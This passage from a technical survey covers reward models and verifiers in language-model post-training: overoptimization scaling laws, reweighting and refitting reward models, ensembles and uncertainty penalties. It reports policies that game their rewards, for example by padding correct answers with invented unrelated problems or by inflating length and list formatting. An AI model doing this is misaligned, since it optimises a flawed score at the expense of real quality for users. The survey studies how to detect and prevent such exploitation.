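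Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses*, add a diversity bonus to the quality score. An embedding model turns each response into a vector, and the bonus grows with the volume the vectors span, so near-duplicates add almost nothing to it. On school mathematics problems, the share solved within ten attempts rose from 87.9% to 91.2%, while accuracy on a single attempt stayed about the same (76.3% against 76.8%).

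In those runs, a reward model scored quality by reading the whole response. When the researchers instead rewarded only the final answer, the policy exploited the change by padding its responses. In one case, it solved a problem about coins correctly, then appended an unrelated question about powers of five. The correct answer earned the full quality reward, and the padding made the response look different from the others. When the researchers scaled the bonus by the response's similarity to the prompt, the policy padded its solution to a problem about Bobby's lunch breaks with an invented problem about Bobby's dog.

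Multiplying the quality and diversity terms might not prevent padding, since a padded correct answer still gets full quality and a higher diversity score. Scoring the whole response did prevent it, but this reintroduces a learned reward model, which may underrate an unfamiliar solution.

### Original proofs and original writing

Rewarding diversity can produce more unusual responses, but it doesn't show whether a reward model scores them fairly. In *Creative Priming* (Albalak, Gabriel and colleagues, 2026), one model learns to write a short hint for each prompt, and a second, frozen model writes the responses. Out of 64 responses per prompt, an average of 22.8 were novel, good and distinct from one another. Two methods that trained the responding model directly, one of them DARLING, averaged 16.4 and 7.6. But the quality term in the training reward came from a reward model, so hints received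 less reward when they led to responses that model scored too low.

The audits by Xu, Huang, Xin and Zhou show that verifiers reject unusual notation. Reward models plausibly also underrate new methods and original prose, because their training data contain few examples, but this is an inference from those results. A direct test would compare scores for work whose quality people have established independently. For proofs, it could compare valid solutions to the same problem by common and rare methods, matched for length and clarity. Hu and colleagues listed human methods that would suit this test, but they used the lists to evaluate the policy, not the reward. For writing, the test could compare original and conventional stories that expert readers rate equally highly. None of the audits makes such a comparison.

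### When rejecting the unusual is reasonable

Most strange answers from an early policy are wrong, and a more lenient verifier will accept some of them. Suppose a second check of rejected answers accepts 90% of the correct ones and 5% of the wrong ones. In the TinyV audit, 38.5% of the rejected answers were correct, so 92% of the answers this check accepted would be correct. If only 2% of the rejected answers were correct, as might be true of apparently new methods, that figure would fall to 27%. The same check could therefore be useful for answers in unusual notation but harmful for answers that seem to use new methods.

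Measured error rates show the same trade-off. Gupta and Joshi report that, on competition mathematics, a rule-based verifier rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, while a language model rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. The factor $J$, which scales the learning signal when errors are random, is 0.90 for the rule-based verifier and 0.50 for the language model.

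Changing a verifier to accept more correct answers can also create errors that the policy learns to exploit. Huang and colleagues added a small language model as a second check behind a rule-based verifier, which raised the policy's average score from 55.0 to 57.3. They then fine-tuned that model to recognise more correct answers. It recognised more of them in a fixed test, but the policy learned to exploit its errors and reached only 55.6. A verifier without a reference answer can also miss more mistakes as the policy improves. In Zhou and colleagues' study, one such verifier caught 68% of the wrong solutions by a weak model but only 17% of those by a strong one, whose mistakes were more coherent.

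Some answers classed as false negatives are also debatable. In the TinyV taxonomy, 85.71 counts as correct when the answer key has 600/7, and 1.3% counts as correct when the key has 1.27%. Whether these should pass depends on the question. Accepting approximations on every question would resemble the tolerance for near answers that stalled Egashira and colleagues' arithmetic policies.

Caution is therefore most reasonable when correct unusual answers are rare, the policy can easily produce wrong ones that look similar, and nobody can check the answers independently. It is hard to justify when a reliable check exists. Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, accepts any valid proof of the formal statement, however unfamiliar the method. Gupta and Joshi point out that the formal statement may not express the intended problem, so the translation needs checking too.

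## Summaries and chat: a policy that outgrows its reward model

No program can check a summary or chat reply the way Lean checks a proof, so developers train on a learned reward model and have to judge how long to trust it. Early in training, a rising score usually means better text. Later, the score often keeps rising while the text stops improving or gets worse, which is known as *overoptimization*. Developers can't find this turning point from the score alone. They have to compare the score with human judgement at many stages of training, which requires many paid labels.

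### A large reward model in place of people

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided this cost by using a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. They treated the answer that this "gold" model scored higher as truly better. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on most of those labels. They then trained policies using the smaller models' scores as the reward, and tracked how the gold model scored the policies' answers.

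The small models' scores kept rising, while the gold score rose, peaked and fell. Gao and colleagues measured how far a policy had moved by $d$, the square root of its KL divergence from the starting policy, and found that the gold score followed

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

The gold score peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$. With the invented values $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.5$, it reaches its peak of 1.36 at a KL divergence of 7.4 and falls back to zero at 55. Larger reward models had a smaller $\beta$, which moves the peak to a higher KL divergence. Larger policies gained less from training but peaked at almost the same KL divergence. A KL penalty only made the policy stop earlier on the same curve, although the researchers warn that this result may depend on their settings.

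Random scoring errors alone would not produce the fall in true reward. If the errors are independent of quality, normally distributed and as variable as the true reward, half of any gain in the predicted score is real, so the true reward keeps rising. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute most of the fall to text outside the reward model's training data. For example, longer answers might always be better in the training data, so the reward model keeps giving higher scores to longer answers even after the extra length stops improving them.

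The same curve fits methods that train a policy directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), where GPT-4 judged quality, this curve's error was half that of a simpler quadratic curve.

More comparisons help, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove a limit on the gain in true reward from $M$ comparisons and a KL budget of $K$:

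$$\Delta \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

Here $\sigma$ is the spread of true rewards and $p$ is the share of possible responses that suit a given prompt. The comparisons cover at most $2M$ responses, of which about $2pM$ suit the prompt, and in this model they provide no information about any other response. The best the policy can do is therefore to pick the highest-reward response among those $2pM$, and the expected maximum of $2pM$ normally distributed values grows only as the square root of the logarithm of $2pM$.

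Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. It fitted well, though for the smallest reward model a plain logarithm fitted about equally well. If the gain is proportional to $\sqrt{\log M}$, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises it by only about 40%. They selected or reweighted the starting policy's samples instead of training a policy, and they chose all the pairs in advance, so their law doesn't apply to labels collected on a policy as it changes.

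### Reweighting the old comparisons

Some errors do not shrink with more labels of the same kind. Suppose a reward model can only add or subtract a fixed amount for each step in length, from short to medium to long, but medium summaries are actually two points better than short or long ones. The starting policy writes 60% short, 30% medium and 10% long summaries, so most informative comparisons are between short and medium ones, and the best fit adds about 0.54 points per step. Even a million more comparisons from the same policy would not change this fit. Training on this reward shifts the policy to 10% short, 30% medium and 60% long summaries, where the length bonus does harm.

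*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, by Johannes Ackermann, Takashi Ishida and Masashi Sugiyama, proposes to refit the reward model for the current policy without new labels. Each old comparison gets a weight, which is how much more likely the current policy $\pi_i$ is to produce that pair than the starting policy $\pi_1$ was:

$$w = \frac{\pi_i(y_c \mid x)\,\pi_i(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_1(y_c \mid x)\,\pi_1(y_r \mid x)}, \qquad \mathcal{L}_i = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_1}\big[-w \log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big)\big].$$

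A long summary is now six times as likely as before and a short one a sixth as likely, so the weights in the example are:

| Pair | Share of old comparisons | Weight | Share after weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short, short | 36% | 0.03 | 1% |
| Short, medium | 36% | 0.17 | 6% |
| Short, long | 12% | 1 | 12% |
| Medium, medium | 9% | 1 | 9% |
| Medium, long | 6% | 6 | 36% |
| Long, long | 1% | 36 | 36% |

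The weighted shares are exactly the shares the current policy would produce. Comparisons of medium with long summaries now dominate, and the best fit *subtracts* 0.54 points per step. This model is wrong about short summaries, but it pushes the current policy in the right direction. If the policy overshoots and writes mostly short summaries, the model will need refitting again.

Ackermann and colleagues train the policy on 100,000 samples, refit the reward model, and repeat, because refitting after every policy update would take too much compute. At each refit they also make the current policy the new reference for the KL penalty, because the refitted reward model should be most accurate near it. Refitting more often gave worse results. They suspect this is because the value network, which predicts the expected reward during training, is inaccurate for a while after each restart.

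They first tried the method on an artificial problem with two-dimensional actions and a bumpy true reward. The reward network had only four hidden units, too few to represent that reward. Under ordinary training, the true reward rose and then fell. With weighted refitting, the policy came close to the optimum in three rounds.

For text, they used the gold-model method. The gold model, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2, labelled about 278,000 pairs and later judged how often the trained policy's output beat a reference text from the dataset:

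| Task and policy | Before | Ordinary training | Two rounds | Three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 17.8% | 62.9% | 71.4% | 73.6% |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 31.6% | 80.5% | 87.7% | 89.6% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 28.1% | 47.3% | 63.4% | 75.4% |
| Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | 27.5% | 64.9% | 78.6% | 79.8% |
| Chat, Pythia 1B | 12.5% | 21.3% | 25.3% | 24.5% |
| Chat, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 39.3% | 66.1% | 68.5% | 69.5% |

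The gains on summaries are large. Two rounds used a third fewer samples than ordinary training, and three rounds took 19% longer. The chat gains are small and could be luck, because only the first row averages several runs. The gold model also lost accuracy on paraphrased text in Wu and colleagues' tests, so a higher win rate doesn't necessarily mean people would prefer the output. A check with GPT-4.1 nano as both labeller and judge gave a similar improvement on summaries, from 57.0% to 70.4%.

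### How much the weights contribute

Weights on real text quickly become extreme. If the current policy makes every word in two 50-word summaries 10% more likely, the pair's weight is $1.1^{100}$, or about 13,800. A few such pairs would determine the fit. In the invented example, the largest weight is only 36, yet 10,000 weighted comparisons carry about as much information as 650 ordinary ones. The paper's bound on the estimation error grows in proportion to the largest weight, so keeping the bound's sampling term constant at a weight of 36 would require about 1,300 times as many comparisons.

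To prevent this, the researchers made the weights nearly equal in all their main-text experiments. They capped the probability ratio at 10 and raised the capped ratio to the power 0.001. The largest possible weight is then 1.002, and a pair that the current policy is $10^{43}$ times less likely to produce still has a weight of about 0.9. The refitted reward model therefore trained on nearly the same loss as the original.

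This makes it doubtful that the weights caused the improvement. In a single-run comparison on summaries, ordinary training won 59.6% of the time. Moving the KL reference while keeping the original reward model raised this to 67.5%, and the full method reached 71.7%, so about two thirds of the gain came without any refitting. The rest might come from the weights, or from training a second reward model whose errors differ from the first one's. A run with an unweighted refit would separate the two explanations, but the published comparison doesn't include one. Raising the exponent, which flattens the weights less, did not help consistently. Win rates were 74.3%, 70.0%, 74.3% and 72.2% as it rose from 0.001 to 0.03, all above the 64.4% for ordinary training. The two-dimensional problem, where the researchers left the weights unflattened, is better evidence for the weighting.

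Even with perfect weights, reweighting can only emphasise comparisons that are already in the data. In theory the method applies to any text, because a language model gives every text some probability. But if the starting policy had a one-in-a-billion chance of producing a certain kind of answer, the chance that any of the roughly 557,000 sampled answers was of that kind is below 0.1%. Reweighting therefore suits a policy that has come to favour a formerly uncommon style, such as long summaries, but it can't help with an exploit that never appeared in the starting policy's samples.

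### Learning from unlabelled new text

*Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (Wu and Choudhury, 2025) presents DIAL, a method that uses unlabelled samples of the new kind of text, which are easy to collect even when labels are not. The reward model first turns each text into a list of numbers, its embedding. A second network, the critic, learns to tell the embeddings of labelled texts from those of unlabelled ones, and its scores estimate how far apart the two groups are. The reward model then trains both to rank the labelled pairs correctly and to bring the two groups of embeddings together, so that what it learns about the labelled text carries over to the unlabelled text.

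A theorem supports the second goal. If the reward model's output changes by at most $K$ for a unit change in its input, then

$$\text{error on new text} \;\le\; \text{error on labelled text} + \tfrac{K}{2}\,W_1,$$

where $W_1$ is the Wasserstein distance, the least average movement that would turn one distribution into the other.

DIAL works well when only the surface of the text changes. On legal questions translated into Korean, a reward model trained only on labelled English pairs was right 60% of the time. DIAL raised this to 68%, and training on labelled Korean pairs gave 69%. When the labelled posts had been formally rewritten and the test posts were the untidy originals, DIAL raised accuracy from 71% to 76%, compared with 77% for a model trained on labelled untidy posts. These changes closely resemble the translation and scrambling of summaries that made LeVine and colleagues' reward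 model less accurate.

The method recovered much less when the task changed. Wu and Choudhury trained a model on ratings of short fragments of argument and tested it on whole student essays. The method raised the correlation between the model's scores and the essays' ratings from 0.52 to 0.58, but a model trained on rated essays reached 0.86.

A policy in training would be a harder case. Bringing the two groups together makes sense if both contain similar proportions of good and bad text. Suppose instead that most of the new samples exploit a scoring error, while most of the old ones are decent answers. Making the groups indistinguishable would then remove the features that set the exploit apart, and the reward model might score it like a decent answer. Wu and Choudhury's accuracy tests don't cover this case, because they used fixed pairs, which contain no text that a policy has optimized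 against the reward model.

*Fine-Tuning Language Models with Reward Learning on Policy* also avoids human labels, by generating its own. Its method samples ten new answers to a prompt, groups those that agree in meaning, and treats an answer from the largest group as better than one from outside it. When Ackermann and colleagues reimplemented this for Pythia 1B, its summaries won 57.1% of comparisons, against 62.9% for ordinary training, and the results varied widely between runs. Agreement becomes less reliable during training, as it also does in mathematics when the majority answer is used as the reference.

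### Fresh labels on the latest policy

Only new judgements provide evidence of whether the new outputs are good. Developers can get these judgements by continuing to label during training, as in the Atari experiments. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a version for language models that refits the reward model each round on all the comparisons collected so far, whereas Christiano and colleagues dropped the oldest ones.

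Gao and colleagues recommend this approach and cite Anthropic's 2022 work on chat models as an example. They also estimated its benefit from their formula. If each of $k$ rounds covers an equal part of the distance $d$, and every new reward model is as good near its own policy as the first one was near the starting policy, the final gold score is

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta\log d + \beta \log k).$$

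With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.5$, a policy that travels a distance of 5.4 without a refresh ends at 0.83, well past the peak. With one refresh halfway, it ends at 2.7. Two rounds double the peak's height and distance, and ten rounds multiply both by ten. This growth can't continue forever, and the researchers expect the formula to fail when rounds become very short. Refreshing doesn't reduce the error in $\alpha$, because new labels of the same quality bring the same random noise.

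If the same reward model labels new samples in every round, its systematic errors recur each time. Ackermann and colleagues describe one such case, *RLHF Workflow* (2024), which repeatedly sampled from the latest policy but used an existing reward model to label the pairs.

Many training systems still keep the reward model fixed. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) gives the reason: a fixed reward model provides a stationary objective, while one that changes during training makes scores from different stages hard to compare. Several methods from 2026 nevertheless update the reward during training, mostly without new human labels:

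- *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) updates a 3-billion-parameter reward model from groups of answers that the policy produces during training. One of its baselines simply pairs the highest- and lowest-scoring answer in each group. That baseline teaches the reward model to widen gaps it already sees, so it would also widen the mistaken ones.
- *Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026) compares the policy's current answers with a stronger model's and turns the differences into a checklist. A judge then applies the checklist to each answer without seeing the stronger model's answers or knowing which model wrote the one it is judging.
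- *AMARIS* (2026) has a language model inspect rollouts for signs of exploitation, such as stuffing an answer with words from the checklist. It then decides whether the checklist needs a patch or a higher standard.

The last two can add new information because the stronger model's answers or the inspection may reveal a fault that the old criteria missed. How much they add depends on how well the stronger model or the inspector recognises such faults.

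Reward models can also fail for reasons other than staleness. In *RLVP* (2026), a model that judged its own rollouts was useless as a reward on tasks where every attempt failed, although it caught all the violations that a fixed rule caught. Freezing the judge made no difference. The paper attributes the failure to the judge's false-positive rate of about 6%, which updating the judge along with the policy did not fix.

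Refreshing the reward model also doesn't help with situations that the training loop never visits. *Keep or Roll Back?* (2026) studied driving policies that improve by following a learned critic's choice among proposed routes. Before training, the critic's choices were slightly better than the policy's own on unseen drives in the training cities. In Boston, which was not a training city, the critic's choices were worse than the policy's, and its false-positive rate was 38%, compared with 16% in the training cities. Critics refreshed during training ranked the Boston proposals even less accurately. For a chat model, the equivalent of a new city is a new kind of prompt. Labeling the latest answers to old prompts helps the reward model keep up with changes in the policy, but doesn't extend it to new kinds of prompts.

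### Reward models built on a different base model

The labels are not the only thing that has to fit the policy. Malik and colleagues trained one chat policy, the fine-tuned version of the open model Tulu 3 8B, with 17 different reward models. Before this training it averaged 54.1 points over nine tasks. The table leaves out three reward models that did badly on the benchmark:

| Reward model's base | Comparisons | RewardBench 2 score | Policy after training |
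|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B | Tulu, or Tulu and Skywork | 49.8–68.7 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Tulu 3 8B | Skywork only | 65.6–66.7 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Tulu, or Tulu and Skywork | 69.4–72.9 | 54.5–56.4 |

The reward models with the highest benchmark scores produced the weakest policies in the table. One of them improved the policy by only 0.4 points. Among the models built on Tulu and trained on Tulu comparisons, a 19-point difference in benchmark score had almost no effect on the policy. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) had already found that, among the best reward models, higher scores on the first version of RewardBench correlated with worse policies.

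Missing labels can't explain the Llama result. One of the Llama reward models was trained on the same Tulu comparisons as several of the Tulu reward models, including answers by the policy it was to train, and the policy still ended three to four points lower. The two base models are also closely related, since both descend from Llama 3.1 8B. Since the training data were the same, the difference probably lies in how each network generalises to the answers that appear later in training.

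Selection among fixed samples supports this reading. When the reward models were used only to pick the best of 16 answers from the starting policy, the Llama models did best, averaging 54.7 to 56.4 on a separate set of tasks, compared with 48.0 to 53.8 for the models in the table's first row. The Llama models ranked the starting policy's answers well, and problems appeared only when training could move the policy towards whatever they scored highly.

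Malik and colleagues also found that reward models slightly favour text from their own base model. They compared how reward models with different bases ranked answers by eight language models to 977 prompts, and the preference persisted when they separated the reward models by training data. A Llama reward model might therefore make a Tulu policy write more like Llama, though the experiment doesn't show that this causes the weaker results. All the training runs used one starting policy and reward models that share its tokenizer, so the size of the effect may differ elsewhere. The researchers advise developers to train their own base model with a high-ranking reward model's recipe instead of downloading the finished reward model.

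## Penalising or rewarding what the reward model has not seen

Relabelling, reweighting and refitting all try to make the reward model's scores more accurate. Developers can also keep the scores and adjust each one for its uncertainty. An answer with a high but uncertain score may be a discovery or an error, and a training method has to treat it as one or the other before anyone has checked. *Pessimism* lowers the score and *optimism* raises it:

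$$r_{\text{pess}}(x,y) = r(x,y) - \lambda\,u(x,y), \qquad r_{\text{opt}}(x,y) = r(x,y) + \lambda\,u(x,y).$$

Here $u$ is an estimate of the uncertainty and $\lambda$ sets its weight. Suppose a conventional answer scores 2.0 with an uncertainty of 0.2, and an unusual answer scores 2.5 with an uncertainty of 1.0. At $\lambda = 1$, pessimism lowers the scores to 1.8 and 1.5, so the conventional answer ranks higher, while optimism raises them to 2.2 and 3.5, so the unusual answer does.

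### One formula with two signs

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive both adjustments from a reward model that outputs a probability distribution $p$ over possible rewards instead of a single score. The score to train on is then

$$\tilde r(x,y) = \pm\beta \log \mathbb{E}_{p}\big[e^{\pm r/\beta}\big],$$

where $\beta$ is the coefficient of the KL penalty. The plus sign comes from averaging over the possible rewards. The best policy's odds of giving an answer grow with $e^{r/\beta}$, so a chance of a high reward raises the average more than an equal chance of a low reward reduces it. The minus sign comes from planning against an imaginary adversary who can replace $p$ with a worse distribution, at a cost that grows with the distance from $p$. If $p$ is a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the formula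 becomes

$$\tilde r = \mu \pm \frac{\sigma^2}{2\beta}.$$

At $\beta = 0.1$, a standard deviation of one point moves the score by five points.

Developers who train several reward models often combine them by taking the mean score, the lowest score, or the mean minus a multiple of the variance. Hahami and colleagues show that all three are versions of the pessimistic formula. The formula approaches the mean when $\beta$ is large and the lowest score when $\beta$ is small, and for normal distributions it exactly equals the mean minus a multiple of the variance.

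For other distributions, the variance rule can penalise too heavily. Suppose eight of ten reward models give an answer 3 points and the other two give it −1. At $\beta = 0.25$, the exact formula gives −0.6, but the variance rule gives about −3.5, which is lower than any of the ten scores. The paper still recommends the variance rule for small groups of models, which don't provide enough data to estimate the shape of the distribution. Even the variance can only be estimated roughly, with a typical error of 71% for five models.

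### Choosing the best of many answers

In *best-of-N* selection, a language model writes $N$ answers to a question, a reward model scores them, and the user gets the one with the highest score. No training takes place. A larger $N$ gives more chances of a correct answer, but also of one that the reward model overrates. *From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) subtracts a penalty for atypical answers from each score before choosing.

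To measure how atypical an answer is, they train a small network to predict the features that the reward model computes at one of its inner layers. The training examples are ordinary answers by the same language model, with no labels. The predictor becomes accurate on text that resembles these examples and stays inaccurate on other text, so its squared error serves as the uncertainty:

$$u(x,y) = \lVert P(x,y) - T(x,y) \rVert^2,$$

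where $T$ stands for the reward model's features and $P$ for the prediction. Researchers who train game-playing agents have long used a similar error with the opposite sign. They call it curiosity, and it rewards an agent for reaching states on which the predictor fails.

Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small chat model from Meta, wrote up to 512 answers per question. The predictor trained only on answers to GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems. MATH-500 contains harder mathematics, and BigBench-Hard contains difficult reasoning tasks from outside mathematics. The table gives the highest accuracy at any $N$, followed by the accuracy at $N = 512$:

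| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model's score | 79.3%, 71.5% | 11.5%, 8.5% | 17.3%, 1.7% |
| Penalty alone | 81.3%, 80.3% | 13.6%, 11.9% | 22.9%, 22.1% |
| Score minus penalty | 82.6%, 81.1% | 12.3%, 10.1% | 18.5%, 11.0% |

With the reward model alone, sampling more answers eventually made the results worse on all three test sets. The penalty prevented most of the decline on GSM8K. On the other two, the best of the three strategies was to use the penalty alone, which meant picking the most typical answer and ignoring the reward model's score. Yu and colleagues think this happened because the reward model is unreliable on problems much harder than its training data.

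Choosing typical answers makes sense when the language model is usually right, but the penalty may also work partly as a format check. In one example, the reward model ranked a long, incorrect solution that didn't end in the requested format first among 1,000 answers. The penalty moved it to 996th. For another question, the penalty moved a short, correct and properly formatted answer from 976th to first. A correct solution by an unfamiliar method would probably also have a large prediction error, so the penalty would lower its score.

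Larger predictors reproduced the features more accurately but selected correct answers less often, 78.4% to 80.2% of the time at $N = 512$ compared with 81.3% to 82.2% for small predictors. A predictor that also reproduces the features of unfamiliar text can't detect that the text is unfamiliar. Predicting the output of a random network, a common choice for game-playing agents, gave at most 74.9% correct.

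These experiments only select among answers from an unchanged policy. A policy trained on the penalised score could learn to produce text that is both overrated and easy to predict.

### When several reward models share an error

Disagreement within an *ensemble*, a group of several reward models, is another measure of uncertainty. Averaging the outputs of five networks removed the spurious rewards in McKinney and colleagues' two-room task. But on text, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) found errors that averaging does not remove, which they report in *Helping or Herding?*.

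Researchers pretrained five language models from different random seeds and fine-tuned each of them five times, which gave 25 reward models per task and model size. All 25 were about equally accurate on held-out data, but they increasingly disagreed about the policy's outputs during reinforcement learning, especially reward models from different pretraining runs.

The researchers had to make the scores comparable before combining them, because each reward model's scores can include a different undetermined offset $c(x)$. Otherwise the lowest score would come from whichever model had the lowest offset. A small training penalty on the sum of the two scores in each pair removes this problem by keeping the scores centred near zero.

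When reward models picked the best of several summaries, an ensemble with different pretraining runs beat the starting policy's summaries 90% of the time. An ensemble that shared one pretraining run did so 87.3% of the time, and a single model 85.3%. A larger reward model judged these comparisons. But reinforcement learning still exploited errors that all five members shared:

- Chat policies wrote about half their answers as lists, although only about 8% of the answers in the preference data had this format.
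- Summaries doubled in length.
- With reward models for factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and left out numbers.

Eisenstein and colleagues explain that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad outputs but underestimate it far from the training data. There, all the members can extrapolate in the same wrong direction, and the ensemble then appears certain because they agree.

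Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove that the scores alone can't reveal such a shared error. Write the score of judge $j$ as $r_j = q + e_j$, the true quality plus an error. For any function $h$ of the answer,

$$r_j = (q + h) + (e_j - h),$$

so the same scores would result if the true quality were $q + h$ and every judge's error were lower by $h$. If $h$ is large for long summaries, nothing in the scores or the disagreement shows whether long summaries are good or all the judges overrate length. Settling the question takes outside evidence, such as a human label or a verifier.

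The proof concerns what the scores can reveal, while a second result gives the benefit of averaging. If $J$ judges have equally variable errors with an average correlation of $\rho$, their mean is as accurate as that of

$$J_{\text{eff}} = \frac{J}{1+(J-1)\rho}$$

independent judges. In Afrin and Shihab's tests, four judges were worth about 1.5, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.56. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only 1.8. The true figures may be somewhat better, because the researchers measured errors against another learned judge, and noise in that judge looks like an error shared by all the others.

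More elaborate ways of combining judges' scores have not clearly beaten the plain mean. In another of their tests, five judges chose among 32 answers to each of 120 school mathematics questions. Choosing by the mean score gave a correct answer to 10.0% of the questions. Using each answer's lowest score, or subtracting a penalty for disagreement, gave 10.8%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The percentages are low because a tiny language model wrote the answers. Eisenstein and colleagues also found the mean at or near the top in most of their comparisons. Using the lowest score or penalising disagreement helps only if the judges disagree about the answers they overrate.

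### Uncertainty from a single model

Training several large reward models is expensive, so researchers have looked for estimates that need only one. One of the methods that *RewardUQ* compares keeps the network fixed and fits a weighted sum of its features $z$. The uncertainty is

$$u = \sqrt{z^\top H^{-1} z}, \qquad H = \sum_{\text{pairs}} (z_c - z_r)(z_c - z_r)^\top + \lambda_0 I,$$

where $z_c$ and $z_r$ are the features of the chosen and rejected answers, and $\lambda_0$ is a small constant. Take two features that vary independently, with $\lambda_0 = 1$. If the first differs by one unit in 10,000 training pairs, a unit of it adds about 0.01 to the uncertainty. If the second never differs, a unit of it adds 1. The method therefore detects exactly those features whose weights the comparisons don't determine. It cannot detect an exploit that the network represents with the same features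 as a good answer.

This method ranked highest in most of the *RewardUQ* comparisons, but an ensemble of small networks did better on one training dataset. The comparisons did not include policy training, so they don't show which estimate would best prevent exploitation.

*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) applies a single-model uncertainty estimate to the group-relative rule. In its motivating example, a policy writes four replies to a request for a brief, practical tip. A good short reply scores 8.0, and a wordy reply full of buzzwords and bold type scores 20.0. This outlier raises the group's mean to 9.0, so the good reply gets an advantage of −0.15 and the wordy one gets 1.66. Training would then make the good reply less likely because of an error in another reply's score.

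Pan and colleagues use a reward model that predicts an interval for each reward, and their policy update gives less weight to replies with wide intervals. They adjust the intervals on held-out labelled examples until the intervals contain the true label as often as intended. This coverage is guaranteed for new replies only if they come from the same distribution as the held-out examples, which soon stops being true as the policy trains. They still report less exploitation of the reward model than with the ordinary update rule in experiments on three preference datasets, and these results are better evidence for the method than the guarantee is.

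Most of these methods rely on an unstated assumption that larger errors in the reward come with larger uncertainty. Singha (2026) states it explicitly in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*. Singha's method discounts a reward when an ensemble disagrees about an action's value or when annotators disagree about its reward. It reduced exploitation by up to 93.6% in small grid worlds, where a program simulated the annotators. The assumption failed for the lists and long summaries in Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments, where every ensemble member made the same large error.

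### Keeping the policy where the data are

A method can also avoid scoring uncertainty by restricting the policy to the kind of text in the reward model's training data. In *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) give their reward model a second output, which predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in the answers it trained on. They call a token *supported* if its predicted probability at that point is above zero. A neural network gives every token some probability, so a practical version needs a cut-off slightly above zero.

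During training, a value network estimates how much reward each partial answer will lead to. Dai and colleagues assign the lowest possible value to any unsupported token and leave the values of supported tokens unchanged. A KL penalty instead penalises every departure from the reference policy, even towards text that the reward model can score reliably.

They tested the method with a gold model in place of people, as Gao and colleagues had done. The reward models agreed with the gold model on 75.9% of comparisons with fully supported answers and 58.1% of those with answers containing an unsupported token. Some of this gap may come from selection, since unsupported answers became more common late in training, when the policy had more time to find text that the reward models overrated.

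With ordinary training, the number of unsupported tokens rose sharply as the gold score began to fall. With the restriction, it stayed low, and the gold score kept rising for reward models of 774 million, 1.1 billion and 2.7 billion parameters. The method reached higher gold scores than a KL penalty or ensembles of four reward models. The policy could also move further from its starting point before quality suffered than it could with the KL penalty.

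The paper proves that, under its assumptions, each update improves the policy until it is the best one within the supported region. The policy can't use a good method that requires an unsupported token, however high the method's true reward. The restriction also can't prevent every exploit within the region. Lists made up about 8% of the answers in Eisenstein and colleagues' data, so their tokens were supported, and a policy could write lists half the time without using an unsupported token. Dai and colleagues add that the reward model may be unable to reliably score any answer to an unfamiliar prompt.

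### Why an exploration bonus can fail to explore

Optimism about unfamiliar outputs makes sense when annotators keep labelling the policy's latest outputs. New labels then correct scores that are too high, as they did for the original Atari agents. If a new answer is good, the policy has found it sooner than it would have by chance. Li, Oh and Li (2025), in *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF*, studied bonuses meant to help policies find such answers faster.

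The formulation they criticise adds a second goal to the reward model's training. Besides fitting the comparisons, the reward model has to make the highest attainable value of the penalised objective as large as possible. The intention is that answers nobody has compared should receive high scores. But for the usual KL penalty, that highest value is

$$\max_\pi \big(\mathbb{E}_\pi[r] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\big) = \beta \log \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[e^{r/\beta}\big],$$

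and the reward model can increase it by adding the same amount to the score of every answer. This amount cancels in the comparisons and in the best policy, so the bonus leaves the policy unchanged. The experiments agree exactly. With and without this bonus, policies built on the chat model Mistral beat the base model 78.42% of the time, and policies built on Llama 3 did so 73.11% of the time.

With some other penalties, the bonus does harm. The *forward* KL divergence averages over the reference policy's outputs instead of the current policy's. The bonus then becomes

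$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right],$$

which is highest when the policy equals the reference policy. If the reference policy gives one answer 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, the bonus pulls the current policy towards the same shares. It favours what the reference policy already does, the opposite of exploration.

Li and colleagues' *General Exploratory Bonus* changes the reward inside the bonus so that it cancels this pull. One version for the usual KL penalty is simply

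$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[\pi(y\mid x)\big].$$

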